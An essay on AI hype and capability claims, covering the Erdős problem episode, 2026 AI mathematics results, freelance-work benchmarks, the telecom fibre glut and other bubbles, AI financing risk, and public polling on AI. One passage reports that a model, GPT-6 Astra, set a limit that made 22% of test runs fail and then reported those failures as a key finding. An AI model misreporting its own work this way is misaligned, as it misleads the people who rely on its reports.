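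Even code counted in that figure as written by AI may have needed human work. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Anyone who expected 90% AI-written code to mean 90% fewer programmers would have been badly wrong, though dismissing Amodei as a salesman in 2025 would have meant missing a huge change in how programmers work.

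Weil is in the table twice, with the same employer and much the same financial interest both times. He was right about competitive programming. At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. A month later he was wrong about the Erdős problems. Knowing that he worked for OpenAI wouldn't have helped anyone tell which claim to believe.

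### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to search for published solutions to them. Their first post was accurate, and in it they joked that the model had "solved" problem 339 by realising that someone else had done so 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, changed this to ten "previously unsolved" problems, and The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers echoed him.

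Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution, as Futurism explains in *Do the Math*. Weil deleted the post. Demis Hassabis of rival Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing".

Weil had an obvious interest in the claim, but it isn't clear that this interest caused the mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who announced on Christmas morning 2025 that an AI had solved problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in 1977. Barreto admitted that he had made this mistake twice. He had no shares to sell, so at least some of these errors come from excitement and poor literature searches. In Weil's case, money may have made the post less careful and its audience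 much larger.

Some critics also overstated their case. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had "regurgitated" answers "as its own" and that OpenAI's path to superintelligence looked "ever fuzzier". But OpenAI's researchers had first described the work as a literature search, and the mistake was Weil's. Finding forgotten papers is also useful. When a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 of Bloom's open problems in January 2026, the model solved four and found old solutions to nine more.

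The real solutions came soon afterwards. On 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. In May another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, at a few hundred dollars each. The same month an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 "unit distance" conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture.

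Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a TechCrunch report that reminded readers of Weil's post when it covered the May result. The reminder was reasonable because OpenAI had recently made a false claim, and the company seems to have expected it. OpenAI published the proof with a paper in which nine leading mathematicians explained why the proof was correct and important. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation".

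### The mathematics results of late 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The next day it withdrew three of them, less than half a percent, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI announced the withdrawals itself, and Retraction Watch covered them in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

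In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the 4,000 problems it tried. The solved problems included 90 from an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important in mathematics. For 42% of them, OpenAI supplied a complete machine-checked proof in the language Lean. Fourteen proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

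One paper shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, so OpenAI could hardly have proved something easier and presented it as this result. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of the result as "complete science fiction".

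OpenAI disclosed much less about how the model found the proofs. It published the prompts for only ten of them, along with summaries that it called "reasoning traces", a label Leech and colleagues consider spurious. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, but the zeta function paper didn't come from the standard procedure and may have taken far more. Outsiders can therefore be much more confident that the theorems are true than that anyone could get similar results with the same amount of computing.

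Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called the day of the release one of the biggest in mathematical history. Experts found the papers hard to read, and Aaronson quoted his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found one proof "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Aaronson used to work for OpenAI, but Moshkovitz had spent much of her career on the problem that the model solved, so she had little reason to exaggerate its achievement. Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for the results.

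Mathematicians have also accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its August papers. The company replied that it took responsibility for their correctness, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). The dispute matters for academic credit, but poor attribution would not make the proofs invalid.

In December 2026 djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The most famous of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved in November with internal Claude models. People produced some of these results with heavy AI assistance, so the count doesn't show what AI can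 do unaided. But Altman's June 2025 forecast of "novel insights" by 2026 now looks too modest.

### Paid work

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer. The Remote Labor Index is a tougher test of the claim that AI can do people's jobs. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as design, architecture and video, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. That result is the main reason to doubt that agents had "joined the workforce" on Altman's schedule.

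By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's slightly older Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. Critics who quoted the 2.5% figure in late 2025 were right, but a year later Fable 5.2's score was more than 16 times as high. In November 2026 a reader commenting on Epoch's article still cited the 2.5% figure as evidence of how little paid work AI can do.

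The index covers only some kinds of work. Each project has a clear brief and a finished product, and the agent doesn't have to deal with a client who changes their mind. A score of 41.3% doesn't mean a business could hand over 41% of its projects, since someone would have to find out which ones had gone wrong.

In its October round of testing, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would an employee's. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which a manager skimming the report could easily have believed.

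In November Epoch tested newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of its benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65% on the office tasks and Fable averaged 17 points higher. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

The 17-point gap comes from a small set of tasks at one organisation, and a law firm might find a different gap. "None on any task" also sounds worse than it is because, as Hong and colleagues explain, Epoch had removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. If testers drop each task once AI masters it, the models will keep failing everything that is left. Epoch was open about this, but a headline about AI failing every task would be another true but misleading claim.

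The definition of "AGI" can cause the same confusion. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, meaning that it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He acknowledges that this definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. People who hear only the label will probably imagine a system that could replace them at work.

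### Reasons to understate

AI companies sometimes gain by claiming less than they could. A company that says its chatbot is as good as a doctor will find it harder to defend itself when a patient follows bad advice, so its lawyers will prefer a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. Strong results can also attract regulators, or oblige a company to add safeguards that it has promised for more capable models. And a laboratory that reveals what its next model can do tells its rivals what to work on. (Some critics suspect that warnings about dangerous models are themselves a form of marketing.)

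Contracts can also give companies a reason to overstate or understate AI capabilities. Under OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would have lost rights to new technology once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from insisting that it was far away, so listeners who assumed that every AI company exaggerates would have misread Microsoft.

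Google DeepMind's statements on how much AI speeds up its own research are a good test of how to handle such incentives. In October 2026 the laboratory reported no significant speed-up and said its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed the above-trend score of its new Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, published by The News International on 29 November, reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

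The two statements could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose human researchers used to improve the models by 10 points a year but now manage only 6 because the easy ideas have run out. If AI contributes the other 4, it is a major factor in progress even though progress hasn't sped up. The laboratory may also have changed its view, or it may have emphasized different points in a formal report than in an interview.

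Either statement could be self-serving. A company that expects new rules has reason to play down self-improvement in a document that officials will read and to play it up to customers and investors. Outsiders can check only part of this. Mantell and Stewart report that in October Argon was closer to the leading models on Epoch's index than any Gemini model had been since February. That shows Google was catching up, but not whether AI was the reason.

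### The book-length critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that people lump together technologies that work very differently. They are harshest about predictive AI, which companies sell to forecast outcomes such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job. In one contest they cite, 160 teams used detailed data on thousands of families to predict how children's lives would turn out, and the best entries did barely better than a simple formula with four variables. Narayanan and Kapoor are much more positive about generative AI, such as chatbots, which they consider useful but oversold. The mathematics results of 2026 therefore don't affect the book's main argument. A model that can prove theorems may still be unable to predict which tenant will face eviction, because much of what determines that isn't in the data.

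Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is more open to challenge from recent events. It argues that AI will take decades to change the economy, because businesses have to redesign their work around it, as factories did with electricity. Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that many doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to redesign anything. He also thinks AI could speed up AI research so much that the comparison with electricity would no longer hold. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with some of their opponents. Both sides expected AI to max out most existing benchmarks soon, and accepted that it might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. Epoch's results a year later look very much like what the joint essay described.

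Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, go much further in *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term and describe chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text. They argue, roughly, that a language model learns only which words go together, while meaning depends on what speakers intend and on the world outside the text, so the model produces its output without understanding. They also argue that the label "AI" hides low-paid human labour and gives employers an excuse to make jobs worse. Presto's drive-through workers are a good example of this hidden labour, and the argument about it would hold however good the models became.

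The argument about understanding has the same weakness as LaCroix and colleagues' complaint about words such as "reasoning", because how a system works is a poor guide to what it can do. In a 2024 essay, Aaronson mocked this reasoning as "justaism", the habit of dismissing a system as "just a" text predictor without asking why a brain isn't "just a" bundle of neurons. Bender and Hanna could reply that they never meant to predict test scores. But many readers will take "synthetic text" to mean text that is only good for looking plausible, and looking plausible isn't enough for a proof to pass a proof-checking program. Readers who relied on the book to predict what AI would do in 2026 would have been less accurate than those who believed Altman.

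Narayanan and Kapoor's view is harder to test, because it allows for very capable models that spread slowly. Even very high scores on the Remote Labor Index can't refute it. It would be much less plausible if companies began handing whole jobs to AI within a year or two of the models becoming good enough to do them.

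## Earlier technology bubbles and what they did to beliefs

The dot-com crash is a good reason to judge AI separately from the price of AI shares, though people who think the shares are overpriced often conclude that AI itself is overrated. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between December 1999 and September 2001, while its annual sales rose from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $3.1 billion in 2001. Investors who bought at the top correctly expected people to shop online but overpaid for the shares.

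Those investors made an error about price, meaning they paid more for a business than its later earnings justified. An error about technology is believing that a machine can do something it can't, or that it will do it much sooner than it does. Past booms involved both errors in different proportions.

| Episode | Did investors overpay? | Did people overestimate the technology? |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Yes | No, but they overestimated the traffic |
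| AI research, 1950s to 1970s | There were few shares to buy | Yes |
| Expert systems, 1980s | Some did | Yes |
| Internet fibre, 1997–2001 | Yes | No, but they overestimated how fast its use was growing |
| Dot-com names, 1998–99 | Many did | Mostly not |
| Blockchain names, 2017 | Yes | Probably |

### The traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, almost everyone in the telecommunications business had heard that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came from UUNet, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. UUNet ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links that carry traffic between networks. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traces the claim's first formal appearance to a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which cited UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. O'Dell also predicted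 that demand would "far outstrip supply for the foreseeable future".

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy*, published in April 1998, states as fact in its introduction that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and credits the figure to UUNet six pages later. The Associated Press then repeated the figure to newspaper readers with the attribution "the government said". Those readers could not tell that it came from a company that sold network capacity, so they had no reason to discount it. Dreazen found that UUNet's parent company, WorldCom, was also the only source behind the Federal Communications Commission reports that repeated the figure, so the two agencies and the newspaper did not provide independent evidence for it.

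Executives and analysts used the claim to justify building more. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and offered this as proof that the supply of fibre couldn't meet demand. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, repeated a version of the claim in a book. Odlyzko collected these examples in *Internet growth* and noted that nobody had produced hard data to support the claim.

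Traffic that doubles every 100 days doubles 3.65 times a year, so it grows about 12.5-fold in one year and nearly 2,000-fold in three. Over the same three years, traffic that doubles annually grows eightfold. A company that planned a three-year project on the first assumption when the second was true would have built about 250 times as much capacity as it needed.

The second was roughly true. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, estimated that American backbones carried 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 and 20,000 to 35,000 at the end of 2000. Growth at the advertised rate would have taken even the lower 1997 figure to about 5 million terabytes a month. The estimates are wide because most internet providers kept their statistics secret, but the uncertainty is tiny compared with the error in the advertised rate. Coffman and Odlyzko worked for AT&T, a rival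 of WorldCom, but other researchers reached similar figures.

But the claim had once been true. Traffic rose from about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996, almost tenfold a year, as web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought in the general public. The mistake was to keep repeating a growth rate that had ended by 1997.

By 2000, simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic had not been doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated that doubling at that rate for six years would have multiplied traffic by almost 17 million. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million internet users worldwide, each would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second day and night. Most had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

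### What UUNet meant, and what its rivals knew

UUNet's growth figure may have described network capacity rather than traffic. In a message to network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) pointed out that by May 2000 O'Dell was talking about the capacity of UUNet's own network, measured by the length and size of its links. At the end of that year, O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling annually while capacity grew eightfold. WorldCom later defended the figure on the same grounds, and its senior vice-president Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, called it "an honest characterization" of the demand the company saw from its customers.

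That defence doesn't apply to everyone. In September 2000 UUNet's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the Washington Post that internet *usage* had doubled every three months for five years, which was false. A company also has a duty to correct officials and journalists when it hears them misreport its capacity figure as a traffic figure, in its favour, for years.

Many engineers knew that UUNet's claims were wrong. Odlyzko (2010), summarising their replies, describes veterans of large networks who had "rolled their eyes" at the claims because they could see how much traffic UUNet exchanged with their own networks. Few spoke up. Some didn't want to criticise a member of a small professional group in front of outsiders. The provider Genuity kept quiet because customers might have taken slow growth as a sign that it was losing market share. Other engineers found the claims useful when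 they asked their own managers for money.

At the end of 2000, Odlyzko met the managers of AT&T's internet business, who had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. He persuaded them that the true figure was about twofold. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the company was rapidly gaining on its competitors, but many people in the room seemed disappointed. Some had believed in the faster growth, and the claim that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get a bigger budget.

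This episode is some of the best historical evidence for the complaint about hype, because there are records of a company with a financial interest making a claim, officials and analysts adopting it, and businesses planning around it. It also suggests that looking only for liars is too narrow, since Odlyzko thinks that few people lied but many had reasons not to correct others' mistakes.

### The glut

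Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* reports that companies increased the miles of long-distance fibre in the United States about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send many more colours of light down each strand, which raised a fibre's capacity about a hundredfold. Together these changes made roughly 500 times as much capacity possible, while demand grew about fourfold.

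Demand grew so little because the internet was still a small part of the network. At the end of 1997, it used about 10% of long-distance bandwidth, while voice calls and private business lines used 45% each. Over four years, yearly doubling multiplies internet traffic by 16, 40% annual growth multiplies private-line traffic by 3.8, and 10% annual growth multiplies voice traffic by about 1.5. Weighted by their 1997 shares, these rates multiply total demand by about four. Planners had exaggerated the internet's growth and then applied the exaggerated rate to all other traffic.

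Optical fibres improved more than almost anyone had hoped, and this made the crash worse. Without those improvements, the same cables would have had a hundredth of the capacity and the glut would have been much smaller.

By 2002 companies were using only 2.7% of the installed fibre, according to figures Dreazen quotes, and bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years. The 2.7% exaggerates the waste. According to Laser Focus World, the glass is a small part of the cost of a link, so it made sense to bury spare strands. Even so, Odlyzko later estimated that about $100 billion of long-haul investment was wasted. Odlyzko (2023) has the impression that much of the idle fibre never carried anything, because better fibre came on the market, although people sometimes say it went on to carry online video. Companies did reuse some of the empty ducts.

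The false statistic alone does not easily explain the failure of the cable company Global Crossing. Its original business plan correctly assumed that demand would double every year. The company expected competitors to have trouble getting ships, permits and undersea fibre, but rivals who wrongly believed in much faster growth built cables alongside its own. Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002. It had also expanded on land and engaged in dubious accounting.

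### Analysts who didn't believe their own ratings

Jack Grubman, a telecommunications analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, promoted Level 3 in April 1998 by comparing bandwidth to an attic, which people fill no matter how large it is. Three years later, in a private email that regulators quoted, he wrote that "most of our banking clients are going to zero" and that he had wanted to downgrade them months earlier but had met resistance from the firm's bankers.

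Investment banks earned large fees for helping companies sell shares, and a bad rating from a bank's analysts could lose it a client. Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, called the internet company InfoSpace a "piece of junk" in an email while his firm was recommending it to the public. In April 2003 ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion, including about $430 million for independent research for their customers, to settle charges brought by the SEC, New York attorney general Eliot Spitzer, and other regulators. Blodget paid $4 million and Jack Grubman, an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, paid $15 million. Both accepted lifetime bans from the industry, and neither they nor the firms admitted the charges.

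The emails are unusually strong evidence that money shaped what people said, because they record private beliefs that contradicted public statements. A rating is an opinion, and without the emails it would have been very hard to show that an analyst didn't hold it. But Blodget's doubts were about particular companies. He could think InfoSpace was junk and still expect the internet to transform shopping. Reading his emails would have helped an investor avoid some shares, but not understand what the internet could do.

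### Companies that changed their names

Between June 1998 and July 1999, dozens of companies changed their names to sound internet-related, usually by adding ".com". Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 of them in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001). In the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares rose by about 74% more than the market's movements would predict. Rau emphasises in *Name Changes* that the gain was similar whether or not the company had much to do with the internet.

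The researchers found no sign that the gain faded afterwards, and called it permanent. That claim deserves some scepticism, because the last companies in the sample changed their names eight months before the market peaked. Rau and other colleagues found the reverse effect after the crash, when companies that removed ".com" from their names gained about 64% over sixty days. Neither gain reflected a change in how useful the internet was.

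A third study followed mutual funds, which pool the savings of many investors. Funds that renamed themselves after a fashionable investment style attracted about 30% more new money than expected over the following year, although they performed no better than before. Flows into a fund are in some ways better evidence than a share price, which a few excited traders can move.

In December 2017 the Long Island Iced Tea Corporation announced that it would rename itself Long Blockchain, after the shared digital ledger technology behind bitcoin. Its shares briefly reached $9.49 and closed at $6.91, up from $2.44 the day before. Fortune (2017) reported that the company had no agreements with any blockchain firms, though it had reserved a web address. Baker McKenzie's *SEC delists the iced tea company that added blockchain to its name* (2021) quotes a press release in which the company itself warned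 that there could be "no assurance" it would succeed in developing the technology, and its blockchain business never began operating.

Jain and Jain (2019), in *Blockchain hysteria*, studied companies that had added "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names. The companies' shares earned abnormally high returns for two months, but by five months after the change the abnormal return had turned negative. The shares of Allbirds, the shoe company that moved into AI, followed the same pattern faster.

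Name changes are good evidence that buyers will pay for an association with a technology, but poor evidence of what they believe about it, because some may only have hoped to resell at a higher price.

### Railways

The British railway mania of the 1840s was far larger relative to the economy than any of these episodes. *Technology manias* (Odlyzko 2008) estimates that investors actually spent £200 million, about 40% of a year's national output, compared with 1.5% for the American telecom bubble. The railway investors lost about a third of what they spent.

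Railways earned £6.2 million in the year to June 1845. To justify what they were spending, investors needed revenues of £30 million to £50 million by 1850, roughly five to eight times as much. Promoters hired "traffic takers" to produce estimates high enough to justify the spending. A railway manager later recalled one who counted the sheep at a country fair, assumed that as many would travel every day of the year, doubled or trebled the total for "development", and concluded that the railway would earn a 15% return from sheep alone.

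The trains worked, and *The Times*, *The Economist* and the member of parliament James Morrison all opposed the mania without having to doubt that. Odlyzko notes that an earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, had looked like a bubble when it burst and like a success a few years later. Investors may have learned from it that sceptics were wrong about railways in general, when the useful lesson was to compare forecast traffic with actual traffic.

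### When AI itself disappointed

AI has been through two periods of lost confidence and funding, which researchers call AI winters. People did overestimate this technology. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The same year, the US Navy was funding Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, and told reporters that it expected the machine to eventually walk, talk and be conscious.

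Governments, especially the US Defense Department, paid for nearly all of this work. In Britain the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field, and in 1973 he concluded that no part of it had produced "the major impact that was then promised". Funding fell sharply in both countries. The researchers had a reason to be optimistic, since optimism helped them win grants. But hardly any of them had shares to sell, so their mistake shows that people can badly overestimate AI even without the influence of a stock market.

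Companies were more involved in the next AI boom. In the early 1980s businesses bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and start-ups sold expensive computers designed to run them. Japan's government launched a project to build "fifth generation" machines that would reason and converse, and the US military responded with its own programme, which cost about $1 billion over a decade. Expert systems were useful in narrow areas but were costly to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for the special computers collapsed in 1987.

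Disappointment with the technology wasn't the only cause of the 1980s AI winter. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises an account by the computer scientist James Hendler, who blames three developments. The American funding cuts of the 1970s took five to ten years to have their full effect. Researchers "disowned" expert systems once industry had adopted them, so the field got little credit for its successes. And ordinary computers became cheap enough to replace specialised ones. If a company went bankrupt because customers could run its software on a cheaper machine, its bankruptcy isn't evidence that the software didn't work.

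The early forecasts were also less foolish than they looked in 1973. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. A program proved a long-standing conjecture in algebra in 1996, and although that proof may not have been important enough to meet their forecast, several results from 2026 are. Rosenblatt's neural networks fell out of favour in the 1970s and later became the basis of nearly all modern AI. Funders who gave up on them had good reason to reject the predicted dates, but many also rejected the idea.

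### When a technology produces a bubble

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch compared dozens of technologies in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) to find out why some produced bubbles and others didn't. They emphasise four conditions. One is uncertainty about who will make money from the technology and how. Investors also need "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology, because they can't bet much on an invention that is a small part of a large firm. Bubbles are also more likely when investors are inexperienced and when a simple story persuades them that the technology will change everything.

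Radio clearly worked in the 1920s, but nobody knew whether the money would come from selling sets, charging listeners or advertising. The public could buy shares in the Radio Corporation of America, and many of those who did had never owned shares before. The company's share price fell by more than 95% between 1929 and 1932, while the number of American homes with a radio kept growing.

None of the four conditions requires anyone to exaggerate what the technology does. A useful invention arguably meets them more easily than a useless one, because people can see it working and tell each other about it. One objection to Goldfarb and Kirsch's approach is that judgements about "uncertainty" and "story" are easier to make after a crash. The approach still helps explain why so many famous bubbles formed around things people now use every day.

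AI meets the conditions for a bubble well. Competing developers sell similar models, so it's unclear who will keep the profits, and the story about AI is simple and exciting. For years the public could buy shares in Microsoft or Google but not in OpenAI or Anthropic, so investors had no pure play, meaning a company whose business is mainly AI. Anthropic's share sale in late 2026 gave them one.

### Is AI a bubble now?

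The Bank of England sees growing risk in how companies are paying for AI. Its Financial Stability Report of November 2026, which Reuters covered in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and that they depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

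Debt matters because it can spread losses beyond a company's shareholders. If the company can't repay, its lenders may have to cut back on loans to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. A central bank has good reason to worry about this even if it thinks a crash is unlikely, so its warning isn't a prediction that AI will fail.

Circular deals, in which a supplier's money helps pay for its customers' orders, make demand harder to measure because those orders are weaker evidence of what the final customers want. In September 2025 the chip-maker Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of the biggest users of its chips. Telecom equipment makers did something similar in the late 1990s. Lucent committed billions of dollars in loans to customers so that they could buy its equipment, and many of those customers then failed.

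There is also evidence that the AI boom differs from the dot-com bubble. AI developers have very large revenues from people and businesses that use their products, while many dot-com companies had almost none. Cloud companies with profitable older businesses have paid for much of the construction, and they can survive a bad investment better than a new fibre company could. The equipment also seems to be heavily used. In October 2025 Microsoft told investors that it expected to be short of computing capacity until at least the middle of 2026, whereas most of the fibre laid in the late 1990s went unused.

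Microsoft has a financial interest in its claim, and O'Dell made a similar one in 1997 when he said demand was outstripping supply. A better comparison would use independent measurements of how many chips are running paid tasks and at what price. If investors are subsidising low prices, a shortage could disappear when customers have to pay the full cost. AI chips also become outdated within several years, so a company that builds too early can't just wait for demand to catch up.

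AI finance in late 2026 has enough in common with earlier bubbles that some investors seem likely to lose a lot of money. Whether the whole sector is overpriced depends on profits years from now, which no one can determine from the borrowing figures or the models' test scores.

### "It's a bubble, so the capabilities are exaggerated"

Suppose, though, that AI shares are in a bubble. How much that should change anyone's view of the technology depends, by Bayes' rule, on how much more likely a bubble is if companies are exaggerating what AI can do than if they aren't. Railways, radio and the internet suggest that the two probabilities are fairly close. If they were 60% and 50% (invented numbers), someone who had thought there was a 30% chance of serious exaggeration should raise that to 34%.

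Inferring from a crash that a technology was overrated is most clearly a mistake when progress in the technology caused the crash. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that it said had been cheap to train. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. The fall was a reaction to an advance in AI, so it was not proof that AI was overrated. In the fibre glut, too, better technology made existing investments worth less.

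A bubble gives people more reason to exaggerate. When a single announcement can add billions to a company's value, listeners should be more skeptical of claims they can't check than they would be in a quiet market.

The opposite inference, from working technology to worthwhile shares, fails too. Global Crossing was right about how fast the internet was growing.

A crash can also leave people too pessimistic. Odlyzko recalls that in 2000 many people thought online search and online advertising had no business case, but Google became one of the most profitable companies in history by combining them. Share prices and investor mood would also have been little help in judging the traffic claim. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated how much traffic there was and published evidence against the claim in 1998, when telecom shares were still rising.

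## What the public believes about AI, and whether promotion changes it

To show that hype has misled the public about AI, researchers would need to measure what people believe AI can do, what it could actually do on the same date, and whether people who saw the promotion hold different beliefs from similar people who didn't. Most polls instead measure how people feel about AI.

AI changes so fast that an accurate belief about it can soon become wrong. In October 2025, AI agents could do few of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects well. Someone who learned this then and never checked again would have been far too pessimistic a year later.

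People can also be right about AI's overall ability but wrong about particular tasks. Suppose that, of ten tasks, AI can do A to E, and someone believes it can do C to G. A poll about overall ability wouldn't show the error, because they have the right total. But they underestimate AI on A and B and overestimate it on F and G, so a manager with those beliefs would assign it tasks it can't do and leave out some that it can.

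*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants overestimated AI agents and tended to treat them as a single intelligence, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. It also cites research showing that people often decide a language model either can or can't do something, with nothing in between. Such judgments are a poor fit for models that are much better at mathematics than at office work.

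### What people think AI can do

The best American polling on public beliefs about AI capabilities comes from Gallup and Bentley University, which asked in 2023 and 2026 whether AI does certain tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. The 2026 survey covered 3,270 adults between 4 and 11 May (Gallup, 2026). They belong to a panel that Gallup recruits at random, so the results should be fairly representative.

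Tech.co's *Survey* reports that in 2023, 68% of respondents thought AI was worse than people at driving a car and 62% thought it was worse at giving medical advice. By 2026, the share answering "worse" had fallen by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). That leaves about 61% for driving and 57% for medical advice. Most of the shift was to "about as well". The share answering "better" hardly changed, except for helping students with homework, where it rose from 26% to 29%.

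Gallup concludes that Americans still think AI performs worse than people on every task it asked about in both years, but the answers were less negative than that suggests. Bentley-Gallup (2023) reported that majorities thought AI did certain tasks at least as well as people. According to Tech.co, 60% thought so about homework help. Gallup probably means that more people answered "worse" than "better".

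Driving is the easiest of these tasks to compare with real results. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million driverless miles, the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in this result, but it has to report its crashes to the US road safety regulator, so outsiders can check the count, though the comparison with human drivers depends more on judgement.

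Even so, not everyone who answered "worse" was wrong. Waymo drives only in a limited number of cities that it has mapped in detail, and a respondent might have been thinking of a snowstorm in Minnesota, or of Tesla's first robotaxis, which had an employee in each car. But many people seem to underrate the best driverless cars. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), 61% of 1,112 adult citizens said they would be safer riding in a car driven by an average person, and 11% chose a driverless one. Gizmodo reports that in a Gallup poll, 6% of respondents thought American roads would be safer if every vehicle were driverless.

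Few of these people were judging from experience. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 5% of American adults had ridden in a driverless car, though Gallup's figure is about one in ten. The rest must have formed their opinions in other ways, and self-driving is the field most notorious for overpromising. If Elon Musk's promise of a million robotaxis by 2020 had shaped public opinion as critics of hype fear, Americans should be overrating driverless cars. Perhaps few people believed the promise, or perhaps its failure put them off the technology. The polls don't show which explanation is right.

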